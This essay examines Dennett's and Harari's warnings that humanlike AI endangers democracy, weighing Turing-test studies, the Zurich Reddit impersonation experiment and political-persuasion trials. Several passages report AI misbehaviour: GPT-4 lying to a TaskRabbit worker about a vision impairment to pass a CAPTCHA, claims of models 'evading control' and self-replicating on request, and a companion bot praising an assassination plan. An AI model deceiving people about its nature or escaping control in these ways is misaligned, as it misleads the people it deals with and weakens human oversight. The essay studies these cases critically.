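# Dennett and Harari on AI that passes for human and the danger to democracy

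## Who gave the warning, and in which texts

In the spring of 2023 the American philosopher Daniel Dennett and the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari warned, in separate essays, that artificial intelligence could make democratic debate impossible. They meant chatbots and other programs built on large language models, neural networks that learn to write fluently from huge amounts of text. Dennett worried that such programs can pass for human online. He called them "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. Harari argued that because people make laws, religions and money out of words, a machine that handles words as well as people do can reshape all of these, and elections too.

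Over the next year and a half, Dennett and Harari borrowed from each other, and by the time Harari published his book *Nexus* in September 2024, their warnings had partly merged. Their early agreement is better evidence than their later agreement, because they first reached the same conclusion separately.

### The two authors

Dennett worked on the philosophy of mind, especially consciousness, and spent much of his career among scientists. He taught at Tufts University in Massachusetts from 1971 until the end of 2022 and died on 19 April 2024 (The Tufts Daily, *Daniel Dennett, Tufts professor emeritus and renowned philosopher, passes away at 82*, 2024). Daily Nous (2024), a news site for philosophers, lists *The Intentional Stance* (1987) among his books. The title is Dennett's name for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, an idea his case against counterfeit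 people relies on heavily.

Dennett objected to humanlike AI before ChatGPT, but the alarm in his 2023 essay was new. *The Singularity* (2015) said that the prospect of AI outstripping its makers and taking over the world had the marks of an urban legend. His 2019 WIRED article, *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, argued more narrowly that engineers should not build conscious, humanlike agents and should aim for something closer to an oracle, with no fear of death and no loves or hates. The philosopher Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who read the 2023 essay in draft, found its tone out of character, writing in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023) that "alarmism just isn't Dennett's shtick".

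Harari lectures at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is best known for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind. He followed it with *Homo Deus*, about the future, and is a founder of Sapienship, which describes itself as a social impact company. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause on AI models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest at the time. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it too. The two held a public discussion in Montreal that May, which Harari joined by video link. He opened by joking, "I'm not a deep fake or an AI" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI*, 2023).

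### What chatbots could do in spring 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and a million people signed up in five days. *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023), a New York magazine profile of the linguist Emily Bender, describes the months that followed. ChatGPT wrote college essays decent enough that some professors gave up grading. Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced love letters and a message telling a New York Times reporter that it could manipulate any user. Weil describes the programs as "great at mimicry and bad at facts".

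Dennett had seen a machine imitate his own writing. In a project called DigiDan, the philosophers Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel and a colleague trained GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, further on Dennett's work. They put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model, kept four machine answers to each question without picking the best, and asked people to identify Dennett's answer. Experts on his work beat chance, but by much less than the researchers had expected. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing. The task would have been easier if participants could have asked follow-up questions instead of judging single written answers, but the model also predated ChatGPT. The blog post *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, from Philosophical Disquisitions, suggests that the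 experience may explain part of Dennett's unease, which is a reasonable guess.

Both men later cited a test of GPT-4 that OpenAI ran with an outside research group, the Alignment Research Center. Harari (2024) gives the fuller account in *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*. The testers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle of twisted letters that websites use to keep software out. GPT-4 could not read the puzzle, so it asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit for help. The worker grew suspicious and asked whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted GPT-4 to reason aloud, it wrote that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

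Dennett told the story more loosely. In an interview that October, Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he said that GPT-4 had apparently worked out that it was being tested, "evaded control" and gone out onto the web. This describes an escape, whereas in Harari's version the testers set the goal and the model lied in pursuit of it. Harari also overreaches a little when he concludes that GPT-4 has the equivalent of a "theory of mind", meaning a grasp of how things look to someone else, since one exchange with one worker is thin evidence for that. But the test does show what both men needed for their arguments, that in early 2023 a program could deny in writing that it was a program when a person asked, and the person could believe it.

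AI could pass for human more easily in writing than in a live conversation with a face and voice. In July 2023, Harari estimated that undetectable live deepfakes, which imitate a person's face and voice and can hold a conversation, were still about a year away, according to The Sociable's *While we are learning to use AI* (2023).

### The texts, from March 2023 to *Nexus*

Dennett gave the warning before Harari did. In Weil's profile, dated 1 March 2023, he compared counterfeit people with counterfeit money, recalled that states once put forgers to death, and asked for laws that would hold AI's creators responsible for the fakes. The first of Harari's essays appeared three weeks later, so Dennett did not take the comparison from Harari. Others had objected to machines that imitate people before Dennett did. In 2021, Bender and her co-authors warned of "extreme harms" from software designed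 to mimic humans believably.

Harari's first text, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, appeared in The New York Times on 24 March 2023. He wrote it with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) claimed that AI, by mastering language, was "seizing the master key to civilization". They expected it to produce a flood of political speeches, manifestos and holy books for new cults, and they thought that by 2028 humans might no longer be running the American presidential race. They also made an argument that Harari has repeated ever since, that democracy is a conversation and conversation depends on language, so whatever hacks language can bring democracy down. The essay does not mention bots (software-run accounts or programs that post or converse online) posing as people. The AI it describes gains influence by writing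 better than humans and exploiting their weaknesses, which doesn't require anyone to mistake it for a human.

Harari raised the danger of mistaking AI for humans five weeks later, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which The Economist published on 28 April. He kept much of the March argument and some of its sentences, but now imagined people holding long online discussions about abortion or the war in Ukraine "with entities that we think are humans". He also gave much more weight to intimacy, which the March essay had mentioned only in passing. He argued that a chatbot can make people feel attached to it and then use the attachment to change their opinions. He proposed a specific rule that an AI must disclose that it is an AI. He ended the essay by asking "Or has it?" after stating that a human generated the text.

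In *The Problem With Counterfeit People*, published in The Atlantic on 16 May, Dennett (2023) quoted the demand in Harari's Economist piece that AI disclose that it is an AI, and looked to the defences built into banknotes for a way to enforce it. His language was stronger than Harari's. He called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted the law to forbid both making them and passing them along.

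Schliesser, writing in June, described Dennett's Atlantic essay as amplifying the concerns in Harari's. That is fair for the disclosure rule, but Dennett had his central comparison before Harari published anything on the subject. Schliesser also observed, only three and a half weeks after Dennett's essay appeared, that neither essay had really changed the public discussion. He blamed competition from a scarier and better-funded idea, that AI might drive humanity extinct.

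On 6 July Harari spoke in Geneva at AI for Good, a summit run by the United Nations' telecommunications agency. His main theme had changed again, this time to fake people. In the session, which Mollman (2023) reported for Fortune in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'*, he said it is now possible "to create billions of fake people" and that this would do to society "what fake money threatens to do to the financial system". Dennett had made the same comparison in The Atlantic seven weeks earlier, and Harari's interviewer in Geneva was Nick Thompson of The Atlantic, according to another Fortune article (Fortune, 2023). Harari does not name Dennett in Mollman's report or The Sociable's, and the parallel with forged money is obvious enough that he could have thought of it himself. He proposed prison terms for those who fake people and for platforms that let fakes through, but he did not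 object to an AI doctor that everyone knows is an AI.

Dennett spent much of the rest of 2023 on the subject. In the October interview with Tufts Now, he said that language models had surprised him and that the most pressing problem was the destruction of trust between people, not lost jobs or changes in warfare.

Harari returned to The New York Times on 4 September 2024 with *What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?*, adapted from *Nexus*. By then he had adopted Dennett's adjective and was calling for a ban on "counterfeit humans". He had written in The Economist that arguing with a disguised bot is wasted effort, because nobody can talk it out of its declared opinions, while the bot can hone its messages to influence the human. He now added that people help the bot do this, since the longer they talk with it, the more they disclose about themselves. The essay also describes the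 case of Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, meaning to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with a chatbot "girlfriend" that had praised the plan. Harari concedes that the idea was Chail's own and that Chail apparently had mental difficulties already, so the case is evidence only that a chatbot can encourage a vulnerable person.

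*Nexus: A Brief History of Information Networks from the Stone Age to AI* followed later that month. The argument about democracy fills its ninth chapter, "Democracies: Can We Still Hold a Conversation?", where Harari warns of "digital anarchy", a public debate run by algorithms, in which citizens can no longer agree on anything. In the same chapter he writes that "Dennett suggests, therefore, that governments should outlaw fake humans" as firmly as they have outlawed fake money. SuperSummary's study guide to the book places the passage on page 344 and also credits Dennett with the comparison.

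Dennett took the disclosure rule from Harari, and Harari's book credits Dennett with the comparison to forged money. But they started separately. Dennett was already attacking fake persons on 1 March 2023, while Harari, on 24 March, was writing about machine-made culture and had not yet mentioned fake persons. Their agreement that AI endangers public life therefore has some value as independent testimony, more than their later agreement on counterfeiting does.

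### Four dangers that the texts run together

Dennett and Harari both move quickly between several harms, often within a sentence. Four of these harms need separate names because each can occur without the others. Suppose a town is arguing about whether to build a road across its water meadows.

**Impersonation** is deceiving people about whether they are dealing with a human. For example, a bot posts on the town's online forum as "Margaret from Mill Lane", writing that she has walked the meadows for forty years and that the road would break her heart. A neighbour who thinks Margaret is a person spends an evening trying to change her mind.

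**Manipulation** is steering people's beliefs or choices by exploiting their weaknesses or attachments, whether or not they know that the speaker is an AI. A widower in the town talks every night to a companion app that he knows is software. The road's builder has paid the app's owner to promote the road, so the app keeps mentioning how much sooner an ambulance might have reached his wife.

**Flooding** is producing so much AI content that human voices are hard to find. For example, a council invites comments on a road, and 300 residents write in. A campaign group also sends 40,000 different letters, each correctly labelled as AI-written, and the clerk has a week to read everything.

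**Loss of trust** means people doubt real humans and true statements because they know fakes are common. For example, a farmer posts a genuine photograph showing the proposed route under a metre of water. Although no bot is involved, half the town calls the picture AI-generated, and several people ask whether the farmer exists.

In his Geneva remarks, Harari presents the four dangers as a single process. In the passage that Mollman quotes, he begins with not knowing whether an online contact is real (impersonation), goes on to bots by the million or billion (flooding) whose posts suit each reader's personality and life history (manipulation), and ends with the prediction that "trust will collapse". It may be a single process, since people who have discovered enough fake users will probably start to doubt the real ones. But each step is a prediction that could fail separately, and evidence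 for one is not evidence for the next. For example, in both The Economist and the 2024 essay, Harari cites Blake Lemoine, an engineer who lost his job at Google after he publicly claimed that LaMDA, a company chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. The episode does show, as Harari argues, how much people will risk for a chatbot. But Lemoine knew from the start that he was talking to a program, so his case is relevant to manipulation and not to impersonation.

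## Dennett's argument against AI that passes for human

### What counts as a counterfeit person

Dennett uses "counterfeit person" to mean an AI system that passes for a real human being in a digital setting. He gives no formal definition, but in the Atlantic essay he introduces the term for fakes "who can pass for real in many of the new digital environments". Whether a system is counterfeit therefore depends on what the people dealing with it believe, not on how clever the software is or whether it has a mind. The same language model can be a counterfeit person in a chat where users take it for a human and an ordinary tool in a chat where they know it is software.

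A companion chatbot that tells its user it is an AI is therefore not counterfeit. It is like film prop money, which is harmless if it is clearly marked as fake. The distinction is slightly less clear because Dennett also feared machines that exploit people's anxieties, and a companion can do that even if it is labelled as an AI. But he wanted devices to warn people whenever they meet a fake, which suggests he thought labelled fakes were less bad than unlabelled ones.

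A letter that a real resident signs and sends also falls outside the definition, even if AI wrote it, because the council can telephone her. If a campaign group invents the resident, the letter comes from a counterfeit person.

An authorised digital copy of a living thinker is harder to classify. The philosophers who trained GPT-3 on Dennett's work asked for his permission first, according to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*. His permission affects whether the copy wrongs him, but not whether it deceives a reader. If a website printed the model's answers as Dennett's own, with his consent, its readers would still be dealing with a counterfeit.

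An undisclosed bot in a political forum, like "Margaret from Mill Lane", is counterfeit however the term is interpreted, and this case matters most for democracy.

### The argument in five premises

Dennett packed his case into a short essay and did not number its steps. John Danaher, the philosopher who writes Philosophical Disquisitions, considers the simplest reading, that fake people resemble fake money and so deserve similar punishment. He rejects it as incomplete, because Dennett slides from trust to freedom to civilisation when he names what is under threat. With some help from the Tufts interview, the argument comes out like this:

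1. Anyone can now make fakes that pass for human.
2. People take the intentional stance toward fluent talkers almost irresistibly, and experts do so too.
3. Fakes that pass destroy the trust society runs on, as forged money does.
4. Systems that control people's attention can talk citizens out of the informed consent that democracy needs.
5. The fakes reproduce and evolve, so people may lose control of them.

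Dennett concludes from these five premises that the law must ban counterfeit people. Researchers have directly tested parts of the first two, but the other three rest much more on analogy.

### Whether the fakes pass

When Dennett wrote, chatbots could pass for human some of the time. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public online game in which GPT-4, with the best prompt they found, convinced people it was human in 49.7% of games. Real humans succeeded in 66% of games, and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, in 22%.

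The same two researchers then ran the version of the test that Alan Turing described in 1950. In Jones and Bergen (2025), *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, each interrogator chatted by text with a human and a program simultaneously, and after five minutes had to pick the human. Interrogators who couldn't tell the difference would pick the program half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, the latter not significantly different from chance.

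Both models had a persona prompt, which instructed them to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture and slang (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). When the researchers told the models only that they were in a Turing test, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36% and LLaMa's to 38%. This supports Dennett's premise more than the headline figure does, because it shows that counterfeiting a person took written instructions that anybody can type. It also shows that in 2025 a model still needed a person to tell it how to pass as human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that the models could appear human but were less able to work out how to do so.

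For the version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, Jones and Bergen recruited 205 new participants and gave them fifteen minutes instead of five. Even with the extra time, by Dolan's account, interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

The main challenge comes from Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*. They also put a human and a program side by side for five minutes, but they paid both the tester and the human respondent a bonus if the tester identified the machine, so the two humans worked together to expose it. They also kept each participant in one role and used a quiz to remove people who weren't paying attention. Under these conditions the AI failed. Rahimov and colleagues object that Jones and Bergen's participants switched between roles over eight rounds, exchanged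 few messages and had no financial incentive to answer correctly. They take the fact that almost a quarter of interrogators mistook ELIZA for a person as a sign of a poor test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the published version, Jones and Bergen treat the same figure as evidence that interrogators could tell humans from machines when there was a difference to find.

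Rahimov and colleagues are probably right that motivated people with a human ally can catch a bot, but this does little to weaken Dennett's premise. Nobody pays the users of a town forum to find Margaret, they have no certified human to compare her with, and they may not suspect that anyone is fake. Dennett needs fakes that pass in ordinary use, which is easier than passing in either experiment.

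Results are similar in settings closer to a forum. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read discussions among several users, some of them entirely machine-made, and correctly identified the human conversation 61% of the time. Machines are less convincing in spoken conversation. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners took the best system for human 37.8% of the time in English, against 86.7% for real speakers. Dennett's claim that fakes could pass in "many" digital environments was right for text, though he made it slightly early.

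### The experiment on Reddit

In all these studies people knew that they might be talking to a machine, but in an experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview they didn't. Users of the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, using accounts presented as those of ordinary users. The personas included a male survivor of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers used one model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts, and another to tailor the argument to that profile.

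To study the danger Dennett described, the researchers had passed AI off as human, which he wanted to outlaw. In their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?*, they reported that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and that no user had voiced a suspicion of AI. The forum's moderators, whose rules forbid undisclosed AI, made the experiment public in April 2025 and complained to the university. The researchers answered that they had checked each comment for harm before posting it and that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish.

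Their data support him less than the delta rate suggests. The silence of the users is decent evidence that the bots passed, although Reddit said that its own systems had caught many of the accounts. The persuasion figures are much weaker. People who post on r/changemyview have asked to be argued with. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, so the human rate is a loose comparison. Most importantly, they had no group of comments that admitted to coming from an AI. The bots may have won deltas because readers believed in the trauma counsellor, or because the arguments were good, and the experiment can't separate the two. (AI can also persuade people who know what it is, which matters more to Harari's argument than to Dennett's.)

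### The intentional stance

Dennett uses the intentional stance to explain why AI passes for human. Someone playing against a chess program takes this stance when she supposes that the program *wants* to protect its queen. She can usually predict its moves better this way than by reading its code. Scientists can adopt the stance deliberately, but people also adopt it all day without noticing. In The Atlantic, Dennett said that the urge to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts".

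Schliesser thinks this needs correcting. The habit is hardly automatic, he argues, because people have often treated animals and other people as mere things. He thinks Dennett ought to mean that companies now design systems to trigger the habit. Schliesser recalls that Dennett had used Cog, a laboratory robot, to make the point that even crude eyes that follow visitors can make them feel watched by an agent.

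The argument involves two claims. The first, that people can't help responding to a fluent talker as if it had a mind, seems right. An interrogator who asks a program about its weekend is responding this way, even if she later votes that it is a machine, and Blake Lemoine did so with LaMDA while knowing that it was software. The second, that people can't help believing that the talker is *human*, is false as a general rule. Interrogators identified GPT-4o, without a persona, as the machine about four times in five. Jones and Bergen found in their 2023 study that people who knew more about language models, or had played more rounds, caught the machine more often.

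Experts had mixed success in telling Dennett's answers from those of DigiDan, a GPT-3 model built to imitate him. The 25 experts on his work picked out his answer 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing and the 80% the researchers had predicted. On two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. Dennett wrote that "we're all going to be sitting ducks", but that description doesn't fit these experts, who did badly but still more than twice as well as chance. A newer model than GPT-3 might reduce their accuracy to chance.

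### The comparison with forged money

Dennett says that societies punished forgers severely because forgery undermines trust. Schliesser doubts this history, arguing that forged coins mainly hurt the sovereign, who paid wages and collected taxes in the same currency and needed to control it. Where gold and silver coins were scarce, fakes could even help trade. States dropped the death penalty for forgery as power moved to parliaments in the nineteenth century, which is hard to explain if forgery had threatened society itself.

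People also differ from banknotes in having no issuer and no official standard to be checked against. If two notes look alike, the central bank can say which is genuine, because a genuine note is one the bank issued. Any system for certifying humans online would first have to create a similar authority, and Schliesser worries that the fear of fakes could lead to a surveillance society.

The other difference is that a forged note is worth nothing once the shopkeeper spots it, while a bot's argument may be just as good after the bot is exposed. If Margaret writes that the new road would flood because the meadows lie below the river, her neighbours can still check a map even though Margaret doesn't exist.

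But what Margaret writes about her forty years in the meadows is worthless once her neighbours learn that she is an AI, because it was valuable only if someone had lived it. Her place in a count of residents who object is worthless too. So the comparison with money works for testimony and numbers but not for arguments. Dennett partly recognised this in the interview with Tufts Now, where he said that fakes would destroy trust "by destroying testimony and evidence".

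Tim Worstall, commenting on Schliesser's post, distinguishes two kinds of forger. Some made coins out of cheap metal, which cheated whoever took them. Others used the proper metal but struck the coins outside the royal mint, which cheated the king of his fee but left the holder with good gold. The distinction applies to bots too. A false memory from a bot is like a coin made of cheap metal, but a sound argument from a bot is more like a gold coin struck outside the mint, and it's much less clear who is cheated.

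Dennett argued that the damage to trust in general will be enormous even if people learn reliable ways to expose fakes, since everyone must then keep checking. That is plausible for strangers online but less so for public life as a whole, much of which still happens in person. One of Schliesser's readers observed that a counterfeit person can join an online quarrel about a school board but won't attend the meeting. Another replied that school boards moved to Zoom during the pandemic, and some people want to keep it that way. Currencies have survived centuries of forgery because people built checks around them, and Dennett gives no strong reason to think that people can't do the same online.

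### Attention and consent

Dennett argues that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls counterfeit people can use them to hold citizens' attention and play on their fears. He says citizens will then either let the counterfeit people talk them into policies that leave them open to more manipulation, or stop paying attention and become "passive and ignorant pawns".

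Schliesser objects that no large democracy has ever run on informed consent. Voters know little, and parties, newspapers, interest groups and officials make up for some of what they don't know. Critics were already complaining a century ago that powerful people controlled public attention. The objection applies more to Dennett's wording than to the danger he describes. A democracy may not need well-informed citizens, but it needs the institutions that stand in for them, and counterfeit people can interfere with those too, because a newspaper's letters editor and a party's canvassers need to know which voters are real.

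A bigger difficulty for Dennett is that this premise hardly depends on counterfeit people. A feed can control a voter's attention by selecting which true stories they see, without impersonating anyone.

### Whether the fakes evolve

In the Atlantic essay, Dennett says that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. He explained the idea to Tufts Now by comparing software to animals. Software copies itself accurately and changes fast, and anything that copies itself with changes can evolve. Darwin saw that domesticating a species means controlling its breeding. Rats, pigeons and bedbugs live off humans, but nobody controls their breeding, and feral pigs have escaped that control. Biologists call wild species that thrive around people synanthropic, and Dennett thought AI had already joined them: "Feral synanthropic software has arrived."

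Dennett's evidence was thin. He mentioned unnamed recent experiments and the story of GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA. In that story, a model deceives a worker to complete a task that testers gave it. The model doesn't copy itself, and no variant of it outcompetes another.

Researchers at Fudan University later reported, in December 2024, that two open models, given suitable tools and told to replicate, produced a running copy of themselves in at least half of the trials. Copying on request is still a long way from evolution, which also needs copies that differ and an environment that keeps some and discards others without anyone choosing. People who run bots plausibly keep the personas that work and drop those that don't. By Dennett's own account, that is domestication, because a human controls the breeding. It may well produce better fakes, but they would serve owners whom authorities can look for.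 This is the least supported of the five premises, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

### What other philosophers replied

Several readers thought Dennett's own philosophy gave him no right to call anything a counterfeit person. He had spent years arguing against philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like humans but have no consciousness. He held that if nothing observable separates the zombie from the human, there is no difference between them. Noetic Engines' *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people* calls it intriguing that the same philosopher would call language models fakes. In the Daily Nous discussion, one commenter asked what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat the fakes as real, given that usefulness was his test for whether something has beliefs.

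The charge fails. As another commenter there pointed out, Dennett never held that a person is the same thing as an intentional system. Thermostats barely qualify as intentional systems, chatbots qualify somewhat, and humans qualify fully, but whether something feels pain or is conscious is a separate question. GPT-4.5 also matched a human only for five minutes of typing, whereas a philosophical zombie would match one in every possible test. Dennett once wrote that a perfect imitation of a wine would be exactly as good as the original, "counterfeit though it is". In that sense, "counterfeit" describes where a thing comes from and what it passes for, so even a perfect imitation can be counterfeit. Danaher adds that even if the fakes were fully the equals of people, an army of them under one company's control would be frightening, as an army of obedient humans is.

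A commenter on Schliesser's post raised a more practical objection, that humans were already causing the harms Dennett describes without AI. People have long used false names to cheat lonely people on dating apps, and broadcasters have long misled voters. That is true, and it counts against Dennett's claim that counterfeit people are the most dangerous artefacts in history, but it doesn't show that AI adds nothing. A human fraudster wants to be paid and can keep up only so many false friendships at once. Software removes that limit, so fraud that societies have tolerated at one scale could become intolerable at a larger one. How much worse it has become is a factual question, and Dennett offered no measurements.

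Danaher cites several early studies in which generative AI helped less skilled workers most and highly skilled ones little. He wonders whether well-educated people, himself included, fear counterfeit people because the technology erodes their advantage, in which case they resemble the king defending his mint. This is an interesting guess about professors as a class, but it fits Dennett poorly because he had already retired, and he told Tufts Now that lost jobs were not the pressing problem. Danaher accepts that a selfish motive would not make any premise false. He also grants that AI can still manipulate people and threaten their freedom, but he doubts that the threat comes mainly from AI's resemblance to a person.

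## Harari's argument that AI's command of language endangers democracy

Danaher's doubt does little to weaken Harari's argument, which starts from language. He says that laws, money and nations exist because people tell each other about them. Earlier inventions could only spread what people had said, but in his view AI is an agent that makes up stories and makes its own decisions. It can befriend millions of people and use those friendships to change their minds. He describes democracy as a conversation that needs free public debate and a minimum of order and trust. If AI takes over language, he argues, that conversation will fail, leading to what *Nexus* calls "digital anarchy".

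Experiments can test whether AI changes minds, and elections give some evidence about the conclusion. The rest depends on Harari's reasoning.

### Language as an operating system

Harari and colleagues wrote in March 2023 that "language is the operating system of human culture", and they listed law, gods, money, nations and computer code among the things that emerge from it. *Nexus* explains the idea by distinguishing subjective things such as pain, which exist in a single mind, from intersubjective ones such as laws and currencies, which exist because many people share a story about them. Harari says that people create intersubjective things by exchanging information about them, in a passage reproduced in a reader's notes, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*. His example is a field in a village without written records, where owning the field meant that the neighbours agreed it was yours, and so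 didn't build a hut on it or pick its fruit.

Harari's argument seems right about property and money, but it supports less than the phrase "master key" suggests. A villager who said a field was theirs owned it only if the neighbours agreed. Similarly, an AI can draft a flawless deed in seconds, but the land will still belong to its present owner until a registry or a court accepts the deed. Skill with words gives AI real power to influence the people whose agreement matters, but those people still have to agree.

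Harari has since made the claim stronger. In October 2026 he appeared in London with the journalist Maria Ressa, and The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "Everything made of words will be taken over by AI". But by his own theory, laws and money also depend on people accepting them, so AI's skill with words isn't enough to show that it will take them over.

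Part of the problem is that Harari uses "hack" to mean deceiving people, persuading them, and producing so much text that human writing becomes a small share of what anyone reads. Persuading people isn't always manipulating them. A chatbot that convinces residents with sound figures on flood risk doesn't exploit any weakness of theirs, so it doesn't seem to have hacked them.

### Agent or tool

Harari thinks AI differs in kind from the printing press and radio because it can create new ideas, while they only spread human ones. He makes this argument in the part of the Economist essay that MindBlog's *Yuval Harari's vision of the end of human history* (2023) reprints, using the example of QAnon, the American conspiracy movement built around anonymous online posts. As far as anyone knows, humans wrote those posts and bots only helped spread them, but Harari suggests that AI might write the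 scriptures of the next cult.

Harari usually makes this point by saying that AI is an agent and not a tool. In *Yuval Noah Harari* (Jiménez Barca, 2026), a July interview for El País, he contrasts a knife, which can't decide whether to cut salad or murder someone, with an armed AI drone, which could decide which building to hit. He also cites AlphaGo, the Google program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016 with moves that experts had never considered.

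AlphaGo shows that a machine can invent, but Harari stretches the idea of agency when he applies it to politics. In a public discussion in San Francisco in October 2024, transcribed in Center for Humane Technology's *Yuval Noah Harari*, he called social media algorithms a primitive AI. He said that companies gave the algorithms the goal of increasing engagement, and that the algorithms found by trial and error that outrage worked and so "decided" to spread it. Perhaps they did, in a limited sense. But calling the algorithms the deciders makes it easy to overlook the people at the companies who chose engagement as the goal and kept the systems running once the effects were widely known.

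The CAPTCHA test has the same problem. According to the evaluators' account, which the Alignment Research Center published in March 2023, GPT-4 had no working web browser, so a researcher acted as the browser and carried out the model's commands. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who examined the exchange, found that the tester had also suggested using TaskRabbit. GPT-4 did write the lie about its eyesight itself. The test is therefore decent evidence that the model could deceive someone, but poor evidence that it could pursue a plan unaided. Robinson, in *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, a 2026 review for Philosophy Now, still retells the story as GPT-4 working out a method for itself, though he adds that Harari admits the word "goal" is awkward for something without desires.

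By 2026 Harari was using the idea of agency to make a broader argument about humanity losing control altogether. He told Ressa that nothing less intelligent has ever controlled something more intelligent, and that chickens don't control humans. This argument has little to do with the health of public debate and would apply equally to a dictatorship.

### Fake intimacy

Harari argues in *Nexus* that a political party or a foreign government could now use an army of bots to befriend millions of people, whereas a radio station can only broadcast a leader's speech to them. The bots wouldn't need to have feelings, since it's enough that people grow attached to them.

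He says that people who argue politics with a disguised bot waste their effort and disclose information about themselves. Arguing with a party's canvasser is different, because although the canvasser won't change sides on the doorstep, they could go home and think it over, and they have a vote. Debate is useful to a democracy partly because anyone taking part might change their mind, and a bot only appears to offer that possibility. The harm from disclosure depends on the claim that knowing more about a person makes a bot much more persuasive, which the experiments described below give little support so far.

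Harari's two main cases concern people's attachment to chatbots. Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, saying he had broken its employment and data security policies, and called his claims about its chatbot LaMDA "wholly unfounded". By Google's account, Lemoine broke the rules for a chatbot's sake, which still fits Harari's point about what people will risk, although nobody had instructed LaMDA to recruit a defender.

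Jaswant Singh Chail had joined the companion app Replika only about three weeks before he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle, according to evidence at his sentencing in 2023. When he told "Sarai", the girlfriend he had created there, that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him, it answered, "Absolutely, I do." To the objection that Chail was already unwell, Harari replies that much of the danger lies in AI's power to find and exploit such conditions. But Chail went to Sarai, which agreed with him as it probably would have if his plan had been harmless.

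The cases show that a few people become intensely attached to chatbots, sometimes very quickly. Harari's argument depends on someone using such an attachment to push a political view that the person doesn't already hold, and no one did this in either case.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran by far the largest test of AI's power to change political opinions. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 models instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The consent form said that they might be talking to an AI. The chats lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message written by the same kind of model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent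 of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models were most persuasive when told to supply plenty of facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when models were simply told to be persuasive. Appealing to the person's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and so did drawing out the person's own views before arguing. Giving the model personal information added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising added more than one point. This counts against Harari's claim that people make a bot more persuasive by talking to it. But the researchers supplied mostly demographic details and a stated opinion, which is far less than a companion bot would have after a year of nightly conversations.

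Across the whole study, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but for a newer version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers asked it for facts and evidence. Nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, which moved people by about 16 points. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate and no more persuasive, and an expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain warns against reading the results as proof that lies are more persuasive.

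Opinions about real candidates moved less. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election, knowing that it would try to persuade them. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. Experiments during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections gave similar results. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. The American effect was larger than a typical political advertisement's, but a two-point rise in support on this scale does not mean a gain of two per cent of the vote. On a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic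 drugs, the shift reached double figures, presumably because fewer people had made up their minds.

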